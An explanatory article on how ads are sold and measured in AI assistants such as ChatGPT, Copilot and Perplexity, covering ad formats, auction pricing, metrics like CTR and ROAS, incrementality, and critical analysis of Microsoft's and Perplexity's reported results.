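# Advertising in AI assistants: the first commercial launches and their reported performance

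## How ads in AI assistants work and how their performance is measured

Advertising in AI assistants is the sale of ad placements in products such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which use a language model to answer questions in conversation. Microsoft began selling these placements in 2023, followed by Perplexity, Amazon, Google and, in February 2026, OpenAI. Advertisers judge the results with measures they already used for search ads and web banners.

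### Why assistants carry ads

Most people who use an assistant pay nothing for it. OpenAI said in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, which is about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Bisaha reported in *A handful of American households pay for AI* (2026) that only 3% of US households pay for AI for personal use.

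Free users of AI assistants cost money because a language model has to compute each answer afresh, whereas a newspaper can serve one finished article to any number of readers for almost nothing. Fortune (2026) called running frontier models "brutally expensive" in its report on OpenAI's plan for ads. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* gives infrastructure costs as the reason for the ads. People on the free plan can switch ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose tools such as image generation. Perplexity also needed money to pay publishers, whom it had promised a share of its revenue, and subscriptions alone did not bring in enough, according to Goodwin in *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*.

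### The main formats

The simplest format is a labeled card below the answer. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT how to keep basil alive on a dark windowsill, it would give advice on light and water, then show a card from a seller of grow lamps with the seller's name and logo, a headline, a line of description, a picture and a link. Microsoft also places ads below the answer in Copilot, but puts a short transition before the ad. Microsoft Advertising named this transition "ad voice" in *Transforming audience engagement with generative AI* (2024). For the basil grower, it might read, "Since your windowsill gets little sun, here are some lamps."

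Perplexity instead sold sponsored follow-up questions. A runner who asks how to train for a half marathon might see, beside the answer, the question "Which Corvid shoes suit wet trails?" with the label "sponsored". Corvid, an invented brand, pays to place the question, but Perplexity generates the answer, so Corvid doesn't control what the runner reads.

In a retailer's own assistant, an ad can be a sponsored prompt about a product. A shopper looking at a tent on Amazon might see "How does this tent cope with high wind?" Clicking it either opens a chat with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, or shows an answer on the same page. Amazon bases these prompts on the seller's product pages and campaign data and charges the seller for each click, according to *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (Amazon Ads, 2026).

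OpenAI is also testing an image ad that appears while ChatGPT generates a picture. For example, a user who asks for a drawing of a cabin in the snow sees several photographs from one holiday-rental company until the drawing is ready.

Click rates are hard to compare across ad formats because a click does different things in each. Clicking a ChatGPT card takes the user to the advertiser's website, while clicking a sponsored question brings up more text from the assistant, and the user may never reach the advertiser's site.

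### How a seller picks and prices an ad

The advertisers' edition of OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" for when several advertisers want to appear in the same conversation, in which each advertiser sets the most it will pay and the system weighs that bid by how well the ad fits the conversation.

In the textbook version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid times its relevance. If a mattress company bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4 and a lamp seller bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lamp seller wins despite its lower bid. It pays the smallest amount per click that would still match the runner-up's score, which is 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50.

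Sellers mainly charge by CPM, the price of a thousand impressions, or CPC, the price of one click. An impression is one showing of one ad to one user. Under CPM the advertiser pays even if nobody clicks, whereas CPC shifts that risk to the seller. OpenAI also lets advertisers choose "conversions" as a goal. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants a user to take after seeing the ad, and OpenAI lists purchases, leads and sign-ups as examples in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). When a conversion campaign uses click billing, the advertiser still pays for each click, even if no conversion follows.

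### The measures and their formulas

A hypothetical shop sells coffee grinders for $200 each. It spends $6,000 on 100,000 impressions, which lead to 910 clicks, and 90 of the people who click buy a grinder.

| Measure | Formula | The grinder shop |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate (CTR) | clicks / impressions | 910 / 100,000 = 0.91% |
| CPM | 1,000 × spend / impressions | 1,000 × $6,000 / 100,000 = $60 |
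| CPC | spend / clicks | $6,000 / 910 = $6.59 |
| Conversion rate | conversions / clicks | 90 / 910 = 9.9% |
| Return on ad spend (ROAS) | revenue credited to the ads / spend | $18,000 / $6,000 = 3 |

An advertiser that buys by the impression can work out its cost per click from CPM and CTR alone. If N is the number of impressions, the spend is N × CPM / 1,000 and the number of clicks is N × CTR. Dividing the one by the other cancels N:

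CPC = CPM / (1,000 × CTR)

The shop's $60 and 0.91% come from early reports on ChatGPT. The Keyword gave about $60 as the CPM at launch. The click rate belongs to a single client of Adthena, a company that sells data on search advertising, and Campaign Asia's *‘Still finding its feet’* set it against a benchmark of 6.4% for Google search in the same sector. Together the two figures give 9.1 clicks per thousand impressions, and $60 / 9.1 = $6.59 a click. (Nobody has reported that this client paid $60, so the result is an illustration.)

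The price per click rises with the CPM and falls as the CTR rises. The Keyword also reported that the CPM fell to as low as $25 in roughly ten weeks, which works out to $2.75 a click at a CTR of 0.91%. OpenAI suggests a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click, which at the same CTR is equivalent to a CPM of about $27 to $46, well under the launch price.

ROAS needs more care than the other ratios because it measures revenue, not profit. If the grinder shop pays its supplier $140 for each $200 grinder, its 90 sales leave $5,400 after supplier costs. The ads cost $6,000, so the shop loses $600 despite a ROAS of 3.

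An attribution rule decides which ad gets credit for a sale. A common one is last-click attribution, which *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) defines as crediting a sale to the most recent ad if the buyer clicked it within a set window, such as 7 or 14 days. According to the same paper, this rule can credit ads for customers who would have bought anyway and miss sales that an ad caused but that happened after the window closed. It also gives an ad no credit when someone sees it, doesn't click, and later buys by going directly to the shop's website.

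Companies that sell the ads publicize their annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. A company that took in $5 million in June can announce a run rate of $60 million, though it has received only the $5 million. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* gives the example of an ice cream brand that projects its annual revenue from July's.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

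None of the ratios so far can tell the grinder shop whether its ads caused any sales. For that it needs the number of incremental sales, the sales that would not have happened without the ad:

incremental sales = sales with the ads − sales the same people would have made without them

The 2017 paper *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* gives a hypothetical example in which 3% of the people who see an ad respond, but 2% would have responded without seeing it. The campaign therefore caused a response in 1% of them.

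The gap between credited sales and sales the ad caused can be far wider. Of the shop's 90 credited buyers, perhaps 84 had already chosen that grinder and would have bought it without the ad, which means the ad caused only 6 sales. If that number were 18 instead, the ad would have caused 72.

| | Most buyers had already decided | Few buyers had already decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ad spend | $6,000 | $6,000 |
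| Credited sales | 90 | 90 |
| Reported ROAS | 3 | 3 |
| Would have bought anyway | 84 | 18 |
| Incremental sales | 6 | 72 |
| Incremental revenue | $1,200 | $14,400 |
| Incremental revenue / spend | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The shop sees the first three rows and nothing else. In the left-hand column it has spent $6,000 to gain $1,200 in revenue, and its ads manager still displays a threefold return. (The table leaves out people who saw the ad and bought later without clicking, who would add to the incremental sales in either column.)

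*Demystifying Incrementality in Commerce Media* (2025), from the industry bodies IAB and IAB Europe, tells marketers to ask "What would have happened if I hadn't run this campaign or tactic?" PPC Land reported that the two bodies' joint guidelines separate incremental effects from both attribution and return on ad spend (ROAS). But Chain Store Age describes ROAS that credits each sale to the last ad as the default on most retailers' ad networks. This measure is easy to compute and tends to make the network reporting it look more effective than it is.

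Advertisers usually measure how ads affect sales with a holdout test, an experiment that withholds the ads from a randomly chosen group and compares that group's sales with those of the group eligible to see them. They need a comparison group because they cannot observe what the same shopper would do both with and without the ad.

### Why the people who click are different

Without random assignment, an advertiser might compare people who saw the ad with people who did not, but the two groups differed before the ad appeared. *Close Enough?* (2022), on advertising at Facebook, gives the example of a user hiking in the backcountry with a patchy connection. That user may match others on every trait Facebook uses for targeting and still have fewer chances to see the ad. Presumably the hiker is also buying less online that week, so a simple comparison would credit the ad with a difference in purchases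 caused by the hike. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) describes this selection bias as often severe in practice.

Assistants add selection effects at several points. An ad system that successfully matches ads to the intent of a conversation will find people who are already shopping. A system that optimizes for conversions goes further by targeting people likely to buy, who may not be those an ad would persuade.

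*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) recorded household browsing over ten months and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain many questions, so the gap would probably be wider if measured per question. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% had no recorded visits from ChatGPT to an outside site.

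Such a small group can produce a high conversion rate with no extra sales. Suppose the two rates apply to 1,000 people researching kettles, of whom 20 will buy one. If they use a search engine, 311 click through to a shop and 20 buy, a conversion rate of 6.4%. If they use an assistant that answers their questions on the spot, only 54 click, including the same 20 buyers, so the conversion rate is 37% even though the shop sells the same number of kettles.

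A similar effect may explain a much higher figure from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, which found that 15.9% of unpaid visits from ChatGPT converted, compared with 1.76% of visits from Google's unpaid results. The agency attributes the difference to people making up their minds inside the assistant and arriving ready to buy.

Selection can also make ads look less effective than they are. AdExchanger notes that many ChatGPT ads appear beside questions with no direct link to a purchase. For example, a person who wants help with a résumé sees an ad for Canva, the design software. Few such people will click, but those who do and then pay may be customers Canva would otherwise have missed. A large share of the resulting sales can therefore be incremental even when the click rate is low.

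### Three questions for any performance figure

The choice of comparison can change the size of a reported result many times over. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) examined unpaid visits from ChatGPT to pages that had been edited to get assistants to cite them. Total visits grew 38-fold from the lowest day to the highest. Between January and May 2026, monthly visits to the edited pages grew 6.1-fold, but visits to the control pages also grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT was sending more traffic overall. The ratio between the two growth figures is 1.75, and even this may overstate the effect of the edits, since the edited pages had been gaining on the others before January.

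Similar click rates can also look good or bad depending on the benchmark. Adthena's client had a click rate of 0.91%, about a seventh of its Google search benchmark. Similarweb, a web-traffic data company, found a lower overall rate of 0.68% but presented it as good news because it compared it with display ads, at around 0.35%, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Similarweb Data* (2026) shows. OpenAI, which sells the ads, says it has no performance benchmarks across advertisers or industries yet, according to Search Engine Journal.

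The companies that sell the ads also count the clicks, and outside firms that publish figures often sell measurement or advice. In MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*, one consultant reported that ChatGPT's click counts never quite matched those in Google Analytics, the tool that many sites use to count visitors, and were sometimes higher and sometimes lower. Some mismatch has an innocent cause, such as OpenAI's own ad-review software, which visits advertisers' pages. OpenAI warns that these visits can look like paid traffic, though it does not bill for them.

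Reported ad performance depends on which advertisers are included. In Similarweb's data, the overall click rate was 0.68%, the best brands reached 1.57%, and the peak was 5.4%, so a seller could truthfully quote any of the three. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that one ecommerce advertiser earned a threefold return on ad spend (ROAS) over 28 days. OpenAI picked that advertiser from tens of thousands and did not report results for the rest or estimate what the advertiser's customers would have bought without the ads.

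## Microsoft Copilot: ads and claims of higher click rates, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant built into its search engine, in February 2023 and put ads in it the same year. That September it announced Compare & Decide Ads and new partners for the Chat Ads program, according to a list of posts by Microsoft Advertising. It renamed Bing Chat as Copilot in November 2023 and kept the ads. In January 2026, Navah Hopkins of Microsoft Ads told advertisers that ads had run in Copilot for around three years, which counts the Bing Chat period. The remark appears in Karooya's *PPCChat* (2026), a transcript of a weekly online discussion among search ad buyers.

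### How Copilot picks and presents an ad

Since October 2024 Copilot has chosen ads from the whole session and not just the latest prompt. Suppose someone asks about the weather in Alexandria in May, then about diving courses for beginners, then "What should I do with four free days?" The last question could match any tour company, but the session as a whole points to a diving school. (Microsoft's own sample screen showed scuba trips in Alexandria.)

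Microsoft Advertising says that ad voice, the transition between the answer and the ad below it, comes from Copilot, but Search Engine Land's *Microsoft is about to change how Copilot ads appear and trigger* described it as a message from the advertiser. Search ads have no such introduction, so ad voice is one way the format could raise clicks. Microsoft's published figures do not separate its effect from that of other differences between Copilot and search.

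Advertisers do not receive transcripts of the conversations. However, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to privacy policies, found that Microsoft's privacy statement allows the company to use prompts and location data from consumer Copilot to personalize ads, and that users can opt out.

Microsoft has also built ad formats for conversation. In June 2025 it launched Showroom ads, which EMARKETER describes as a split screen where the brand answers questions on one side and Copilot stays open on the other. Ryze's *Ads in Microsoft Copilot* lists them as available only in a pilot. In April 2026 Microsoft announced AI Max for Search, which matches ads to conversational queries without relying only on the advertiser's keywords. DesignRush's *Microsoft AI Max Places Search Ads Inside Copilot Responses* says a feature called Offer Highlights can show details such as free shipping inside a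 chat.

### Buying the ads and reading the results

Advertisers cannot buy Copilot ads separately. Microsoft assembles them from the text, images and product data in existing search campaigns, according to Microsoft Advertising's *How generative AI is reshaping search* (2025). *How to Advertise in Microsoft Copilot* (Samycia, 2026), a guide that relays Microsoft's help documentation, says that eligible campaigns are included automatically and that advertisers cannot opt out of Copilot separately.

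Microsoft recommends Performance Max, a campaign type in which its software spreads one budget across all its ad space. Hopkins said these campaigns were 2.8 times more likely to appear in Copilot than others, and attributed this to their flexibility, not to any preference by Microsoft. Advertisers who want to appear in Copilot therefore have a reason to choose the campaign type that gives them the least control over where their money goes.

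Advertisers in the same discussion asked where they could see their Copilot results. Hopkins replied that Microsoft had no plans for a Copilot performance report "due to privacy concerns". Carolina Torres, one of the advertisers, suggested that totals for spend, impressions, clicks and conversions would be enough, without the content of any conversation. Hopkins said only that Microsoft had heard the feedback.

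Privacy justifies withholding prompts, but it is a weak reason to withhold a total across thousands of conversations. In a very small campaign, though, a report of one click might point to one person. Microsoft already records who saw an ad in Copilot. Hopkins said Copilot impressions count toward impression-based remarketing, which lets an advertiser target or exclude people who have seen its earlier ads.

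The missing totals can cost advertisers money. Another participant complained of spending half of a search campaign's budget on display placements that produced no conversions. That advertiser could see in the account where the money had gone. If Copilot performed just as badly, its results would be averaged with the rest of the campaign's, and the advertiser couldn't spot the loss.

Reporting to advertisers improved somewhat in 2026. Microsoft Advertising's *Providing more transparency for your Performance Max campaigns* (2026) announced figures for clicks, spend and conversions on each website where an ad ran, but did not mention separate figures for Copilot. In September, Samycia wrote that the detail in Copilot reporting may vary by campaign type, account and market.

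### Microsoft's performance claims

Microsoft Advertising's *73% higher CTRs* (2025) has the fullest set of figures. The company's head of advertiser analytics and its general manager for AI in ads wrote the post, which ends by inviting advertisers to book a free consultation before the holiday season.

| Published | Claim for Copilot | Baseline | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | CTR 69% higher, conversion rate 76% higher | Traditional search, for "lower funnel ad types" | June to August 2024, no markets listed |
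| July 2025 | "Twice the click-through rates" | Not stated | No footnote |
| August 2025 | CTR 73% higher, conversion rate 16% higher, customer journeys 33% shorter | Traditional search | Microsoft's own sites worldwide, February to May 2025 |
| August 2025 | Quick returns after a click 19% to 59% lower | Search ads of the same type | Microsoft's own sites worldwide, February to May 2025 |
| August 2025 | 53% more purchases within 30 minutes, or 194% with shopping intent | Not spelled out | Edge browser users worldwide, December 21 to 31, 2024 |
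| January 2026 | The same 53%, and purchases 194% more likely with shopping intent | Journeys without Copilot | "Microsoft Internal Data, August 2025" |
| January 2026 | "53% higher relevancy" | Search results pages | "Determined by conversions", no dates |

Microsoft gave no absolute rates for any of these claims and described none of them as a randomized comparison. A 73% higher CTR could mean 1.73% compared with 1%, or 8.65% compared with 5%.

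The claimed increase in click-through rate (CTR) also varies from post to post. Microsoft Advertising's *Unlocking the power and potential of generative AI for advertisers and publishers* (2024) reported that multimedia ads, which are built around a large image, had triple the CTR of search pages. PPC Land's *AI powered search transforms advertising landscape* relayed a figure of 1.5 times for AI search. The claims of twice the CTR and of 73% appeared five weeks apart. Different ad types and dates may explain all of the variation, but readers cannot tell whether they do.

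Microsoft's claimed click advantage over search rose from 69% in 2024 to 73% in 2025, while its claimed conversion advantage fell from 76% to 16%. If the conversion rate means conversions per click, these figures imply about 3.0 times as many conversions per impression as search in 2024 (1.69 × 1.76) and about 2.0 times in 2025 (1.73 × 1.16). The 2024 comparison covered "lower funnel" ads, which are aimed at people close to buying, so the two years may not be comparable. Microsoft put the 73% in its headline and did not mention the previous year's conversion figure.

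### How the click rate can rise without a better format

Copilot could score higher than search on both measures even if its format added nothing, because Microsoft decides which conversations show ads. Suppose there are two kinds of user, and each behaves the same way in search and in Copilot. People who are ready to buy click on 6% of the ads they see and buy after 10% of those clicks. People who are only browsing click on 1% and buy after 2% of those clicks.

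The only difference between search and Copilot is the share of ad impressions that go to people ready to buy, which is 40% in search and 84% in Copilot. Copilot's share is higher because the system uses the whole conversation to assess whether someone is ready to buy, and doesn't show an ad when the signs are weak. The last column shows the result if Copilot advertises only to people ready to buy.

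| Per million impressions | Search | Copilot, 84% ready to buy | Copilot, 100% ready to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 30,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| CTR | 3.0% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Purchases | 2,520 | 5,072 | 6,000 |
| Conversion rate | 8.4% | 9.75% | 10% |

In the middle column, Copilot's CTR is 73% higher than search's and its conversion rate is 16% higher, matching Microsoft's results for 2025. In the last column, its CTR is twice search's. The inputs are invented and were chosen to give these results, so the table shows only that selection could have produced the real figures even if the ad format had no effect.

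Copilot could also have a higher CTR without any difference between its users and search users. Microsoft shows fewer ads in Copilot than on a search results page, and CTR is the number of clicks divided by the number of ads shown. For example, if 100 search pages with four ads each get 8 clicks, and 100 Copilot answers with two ads each get 7 clicks, the CTRs are 2% and 3.5%. Copilot's CTR is then 75% higher, even though its users clicked on fewer ads.

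Finding the right conversations is still a useful service. But when advertisers pay by the click, most of the benefit of a higher CTR goes to Microsoft, which would earn 73% more per impression at an unchanged price per click. Advertisers benefit from a higher conversion rate. If it rises by 16% and clicks cost the same, each conversion costs about 14% less, though this figure doesn't account for buyers who would have bought anyway.

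Microsoft does run randomized experiments on its ads. A footnote in Microsoft Advertising's *An ads ecosystem built for the AI era* (2026) reports that CTR was 5% higher for search campaigns that used AI-optimized text than for a control group with the feature turned off. That experiment tested a different and smaller change, so the 5% doesn't estimate Copilot's effect, but it shows that Microsoft could run such a test and describe it in a sentence. The same post reports that Performance Max brought 8% more incremental conversions on average, but that figure covers all of Microsoft's ad space, and its footnote gives only the dates and the region.

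### Faster purchases, shorter journeys and quick returns

The claim of 53% more purchases is about people who used Copilot, whether or not they saw an ad there. Microsoft has also changed the claim's wording. In August 2025 it introduced the figure with the words "In journeys that led to a purchase". If every journey in the comparison ended in a purchase, the figure mainly measures how soon people bought. For example, if 46 of 100 buyers who used Copilot bought within 30 minutes, compared with 30 of 100 buyers who did not use it, the Copilot group made 53% more purchases in that time, though both groups bought the same amount overall.

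Microsoft Advertising's *Conversations that Convert* (2026) dropped the opening condition and said that journeys with Copilot "led to 53% more purchases" in that window than journeys without it. Its footnote dates the data to August 2025, but the figures match those in the August 2025 post, whose footnote dates them to the last eleven days of December 2024. The results were therefore probably about a year old when merchants read them in January 2026.

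That earlier footnote raises other problems. Microsoft inferred purchases from web addresses, presumably those of order confirmation pages. It also gives the window as "30 minutes before and after Copilot interaction". This could mean that Microsoft compared purchases before a chat with purchases after it. An increase would then be unsurprising, because people tend to ask about a product before they buy it. It could also mean that the count includes purchases made before the chat, which Copilot cannot have caused. Microsoft also does not explain what the window is measured from in a journey without Copilot.

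The 194% figure applies to people with shopping intent. An increase of 194% means a purchase rate 2.94 times as high, which could be a rise from 1% to 2.9% or from 10% to 29%. Comparing only shoppers removes some of the difference between the groups, but someone who asks an assistant to compare three pairs of boots may still be closer to buying than someone who types "boots" into a search box.

Microsoft interprets the 33% shorter journeys as fewer steps to a conversion. In April 2024 it had measured journeys by time instead, and said that Copilot cut them from nearly 30 days to just over 20, also about a third. One Copilot answer can replace several searches, so a drop in steps is plausible and useful to the customer, but it doesn't necessarily bring the shop more sales.

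Microsoft counts a quick return when a user clicks on an ad and goes back to the search results page in under 20 seconds. The rate of quick returns was lower in Copilot than in search by 59% for multimedia ads, 53% for dynamic search ads, 52% for responsive search ads and 19% for shopping ads. Microsoft takes this as a sign of satisfaction, but a Copilot user who leaves a disappointing shop may have no results page to go back to, and has fewer other ads to try. Unless Microsoft adapted the measure for chat, some of the gap comes from the layout.

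### What outsiders have found

No outside analyst has confirmed or refuted the 73% figure, which the trade press mostly repeated. PPC Land's *Microsoft Copilot achieves 73% higher click-through rates in advertising study* reported that the data covered November 2024 to May 2025, but the period given in Microsoft's footnote for the click figures begins in February. Ryze, which sells advertising software, also printed the longer period.

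Ryze also relayed a case study of Samsung, which had three times the CTR, revenue up 143% on the year before, and double the return on ad spend around Black Friday 2024. The year-on-year comparison includes the effects of any changes in budget, prices and products, as well as any effect of Copilot. Microsoft also chose to publicize a success, and other advertisers can't compare their Copilot results with Samsung's.

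Some marketers have questioned the amount of traffic more than the click rate. *What's New with Microsoft Ads + Copilot* (2026), by the marketing agency ResponseMine, advised companies new to Bing to ask first whether it would bring them enough traffic. Microsoft said in July 2025 that traditional search remained the main high-volume opportunity for advertisers. Axios' *Microsoft turns Copilot chats into a checkout lane* (2026) reported that the Copilot apps had more than 100 million monthly users, but that total includes people who use them at work.

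### Checkout, and Copilot ads in late 2026

On January 8, 2026, Microsoft launched Copilot Checkout, which lets shoppers in the United States pay for a product without leaving the chat. Merchants connect through PayPal, Shopify and Stripe, and the first sellers included Urban Outfitters, Ashley Furniture and shops on Etsy. The shop remains the merchant of record, the business legally responsible for the sale, and keeps the customer's data. Merchants on Shopify join automatically unless they opt out, while others have to apply.

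By April, Checkout had reached the mobile app and more than half a million merchants, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Advertising Releases New AI Features* (2026). That figure is for merchants, not orders, and automatic enrollment probably accounts for much of it. Checkout could eventually improve Microsoft's evidence, because a payment inside Copilot records a purchase that Microsoft would otherwise have to infer from a web address.

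Microsoft launched Brand Agents, assistants that answer questions on a shop's own website, on the same day as Checkout. It reported that at Alexander Del Rossa, a sleepwear retailer, agent-assisted visits converted at over three times the rate of other visits. Visitors who ask about sizes or returns are likely to be closer to buying than those who don't, so this comparison has the same weakness as the click rates.

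Ads spread further into Microsoft's products that autumn. At the end of October, *Microsoft Bing Showing Ads Within Copilot AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported ads inside the summaries that Copilot writes at the top of Bing's search pages. Schwartz could not get one to appear and relied on a reader's screenshot, but Microsoft confirmed the ads about three weeks later (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Ads In AI Overviews on Bing*). In late November, some users were also seeing ads in Copilot's own responses. Schwartz thought these were not new but had never covered them, although Microsoft had been selling ads in the assistant for more than three years (Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Advertising Ads In Copilot*).

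Microsoft is also changing Copilot's audience. In August it began to merge its consumer and workplace Copilot apps, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unifies Consumer and Enterprise Copilot in Push for Single AI Platform* (2026). Bing's search pages now include Copilot's summaries and their ads, so any new comparison between Copilot and "traditional search" will depend on whether Microsoft counts these as Copilot or as search.

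## Perplexity: sponsored follow-up questions, 2024 to 2026

Perplexity, a San Francisco start-up whose assistant answers questions from web pages and cites them, began selling sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024 and phased them out about a year later. It designed the format itself because it had no ad business to draw on, whereas Microsoft could fill Copilot with ads from its existing search campaigns.

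### The idea

Perplexity already suggested related questions after each answer, and it planned to let brands pay to suggest one. Dmitry Shevelenko, its chief business officer, described the plan in an interview for S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Perplexity AI aims to move search past links to provide answers* (2024), and said that 40% of questions had a follow-up. For example, someone researching handbags might see a sponsored question about why Chanel has such enduring appeal, and the answer would be the same as if the user had asked it unprompted.

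Shevelenko said the average question on Perplexity was ten words long, compared with about two for a Google search, because people came to explore a subject rather than to find a site they already had in mind. He wanted users to prefer the version with ads, which he called "a very high bar".

Even if Perplexity answers a sponsored question honestly, the question's wording can favor the brand. The Chanel question takes the brand's appeal for granted, so the answer only has to explain it, whereas "Is a Chanel handbag worth the price?" could be answered no. It therefore matters who writes the question. Perplexity changed its plans for who would write it and for how much say the advertiser would have over the answer.

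| Date and source | The question | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Shevelenko's interview | The brand suggests it | The same as for an unpaid question |
| Mid-2024, pitch deck for advertisers | Author not stated | Approved ahead of time, and can be locked |
| September 2024, Financial Times report | Brands bid for it | AI writes it and the advertiser approves it |
| November 2024, launch | Perplexity's AI writes it, by a later account | Perplexity's AI writes it, and brands do not write or edit it |

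The second row comes from the slides Perplexity showed to advertisers, and the third comes from PYMNTS's *AI Firm Perplexity Reportedly Plans New Advertising Model*. The "later account" comes from The Keyword's *Perplexity tests ‘sponsored follow-up question’ ads*, which relays Business Insider's reporting.

Perplexity could lock answers without strictly breaking its launch promise, because a brand that approves or rejects a fixed text has neither written nor edited it. The brand would still have some control over what users read. Locking would also undercut Shevelenko's claim that paid and unpaid questions get the same answer. If a brand recalled a product a month after approving an answer, users who clicked the sponsored question might not learn of the recall, although users who typed the same question would. Perplexity has not said publicly whether it ever locked an answer for a paying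 advertiser.

### What a user saw

AdExchanger's *A Peek Behind The Curtain At Perplexity's Nascent But Growing Ads Business* described one ad in the spring of 2025. The reporter asked Perplexity, "What is the best ice cream?" and got an ordinary answer. At the bottom of the page, Perplexity listed related questions under the heading "People also ask", and it sometimes reserved the first place for a sponsor. Here the sponsored question was "Does Whole Foods Market carry freshly made desserts, cookies, and sweets?"

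Clicking the question, which Whole Foods had paid for, brought up an answer that described the store's desserts using material from Reddit users. This is some evidence that Perplexity kept advertisers from influencing its answers, but it is only one example.

Perplexity also sold image and video ads beside the answer, and it labeled these as sponsored, as it did the questions. In its pitch deck, it offered an "answer page takeover", which gave one advertiser all the ad space on a page. The deck also included a setting that kept ads away from questions containing particular words.

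Taz Patel, who became head of advertising in December 2024, told AdExchanger that relevance mattered most in choosing an ad, and that Perplexity did not think in terms of "bids or budgets". Large advertisers wanted to reuse the keyword lists from their search campaigns, but Patel said the system did not work that way.

### The launch and the publishers' share

Perplexity started showing the ads to users in the United States in November 2024. Goodwin lists the first partners as the job site Indeed, Whole Foods Market, and two ad-buying agencies, Universal McCann and PMG. Perplexity said in its announcement, which TechRound quotes, that the content of answers "will not be influenced by advertisers". In the pitch deck, it had offered early partners exclusive rights to a product category until the end of the year.

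Perplexity had promised publishers a share of its ad revenue in July 2024, after Forbes and Wired accused it of plagiarism. Nieman Lab explained that if an answer drew on a Time article and a sponsored question appeared below the answer, Time would get a cut. A publisher with three articles in the same answer would get three times the share.

Tobitt (2024) reported in *How AI search tool Perplexity is sharing ad revenue with publishers* that Perplexity had begun paying publishers small amounts by December, and that their share was believed to be capped at 25%. Jessica Chan, who ran publisher partnerships at Perplexity, said the company aimed to show ads on most or all related questions, and expected to expand "more aggressively" in 2025.

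### Price, volume and revenue

The only reported price dates from before the launch. In August 2024 NBC New York carried a CNBC story in which one unnamed person said that Perplexity would charge a CPM of more than $50. The story compared this with typical CPMs of about $2.50 for desktop display ads and $11.10 for mobile video ads. *Perplexity wanted to make Google obsolete. What now?*, published by Cafetech in English, also gives a price above $50, but the figure may come from the same story. Patel later confirmed that Perplexity charged by the impression but did not give a price.

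The ads brought in $20,000 in the last quarter of 2024, according to a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site. Wallstreetcn relayed the figure in *The slogan "Disrupt Google" is loud, and the financing valuation is high* (2025). An earlier article in The Information put Perplexity's total revenue that year at $34 million and its cash burn at about $65 million. Ads made up about 0.06% of revenue, which fits the "less than 0.1%" in Influencer Marketing Hub's *Perplexity’s Ad Pause Exposes the Challenges of Monetizing Generative Search*.

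At a CPM of $50, $20,000 buys 400,000 impressions, or more if the first partners paid a lower rate. Perplexity was handling about 100 million questions a week at the time, so at one ad per question, it would have shown 400,000 ads in about 40 minutes. The publishers' quarter of the $20,000 would have been $5,000, or less than $280 each for the more than 18 publishers Perplexity had signed up by December.

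Ad revenue does not seem to have grown in 2025. After Patel left that August, Perplexity's head of communication, Jesse Dwyer, said that ads made up less than 0.01% of the company's "nine-figure revenues", according to Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity’s ad business*. Six months later, Perplexity's executives gave an annualized revenue run rate of roughly $200 million. Even at that rate, ads would have earned less than $20,000 a year, which is less than they had earned in their first few weeks.

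Perplexity kept the program small on purpose. Dwyer said it had accepted less than 0.5% of the advertisers who applied directly. Patel had said in the spring that there were "less than a dozen" advertisers. If there were eleven, more than 2,200 must have applied. Dan Roberts of the agency Assembly Global confirmed that Perplexity had turned down some of his clients.

### Results that nobody published

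Perplexity never published impression counts, click-through rates, conversion rates or return on ad spend for its sponsored questions. It also reported no holdout test, so there is no public estimate of incremental sales.

Perplexity's pitch deck promised advertisers private reports on impressions, clicks on the sponsored question and clicks on links to the advertiser's site. It did not list purchases or other conversions. Despite the promised reports, two ad buyers told Adweek that they had struggled to measure click-through rates and return on ad spend because Perplexity's tools fell short of what established sellers offer, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results*.

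Advertisers would have struggled to get a good return at that price, because users had to click twice to reach an advertiser's site. Suppose that 1% of people who saw a sponsored question clicked it, and that 10% of those then followed a link to the brand's site. A thousand impressions would produce one visit, at a cost of $50. Both rates are hypothetical, but even doubling both would only lower the cost to $12.50 per visit.

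Perplexity answered that its ads were meant to build brand awareness rather than produce immediate sales. Advertisers can measure awareness too, usually by surveying people who saw an ad and people who did not, but Perplexity published no such survey.

Six media buyers gave their views in Digiday's *Perplexity has offered ads for half a year*. Robert Kurtz of Basis Technologies said clients were interested but not ready to spend, because of Perplexity's small audience and its focus on awareness. Perplexity had about 22 million active users at the time, compared with around 400 million for ChatGPT. Ryan Bopp of the agency Eden Collective had bought no ads, and mentioned the CPM and the lack of any demonstrated return. Wallstreetcn reported that some clients who did advertise were unhappy that they could not make their logos more prominent.

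### How the ads ended

Patel left after nine months, and Perplexity named no immediate successor. Buyers told Digiday they had been unable to get meetings even before then. In October 2025 Chan said at Advertising Week in New York that Perplexity was not taking new advertisers and had no current plans for ads in Comet, its web browser. The existing ads were still running, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers*, and Chan said the company did not want to overwhelm users with ads too quickly.

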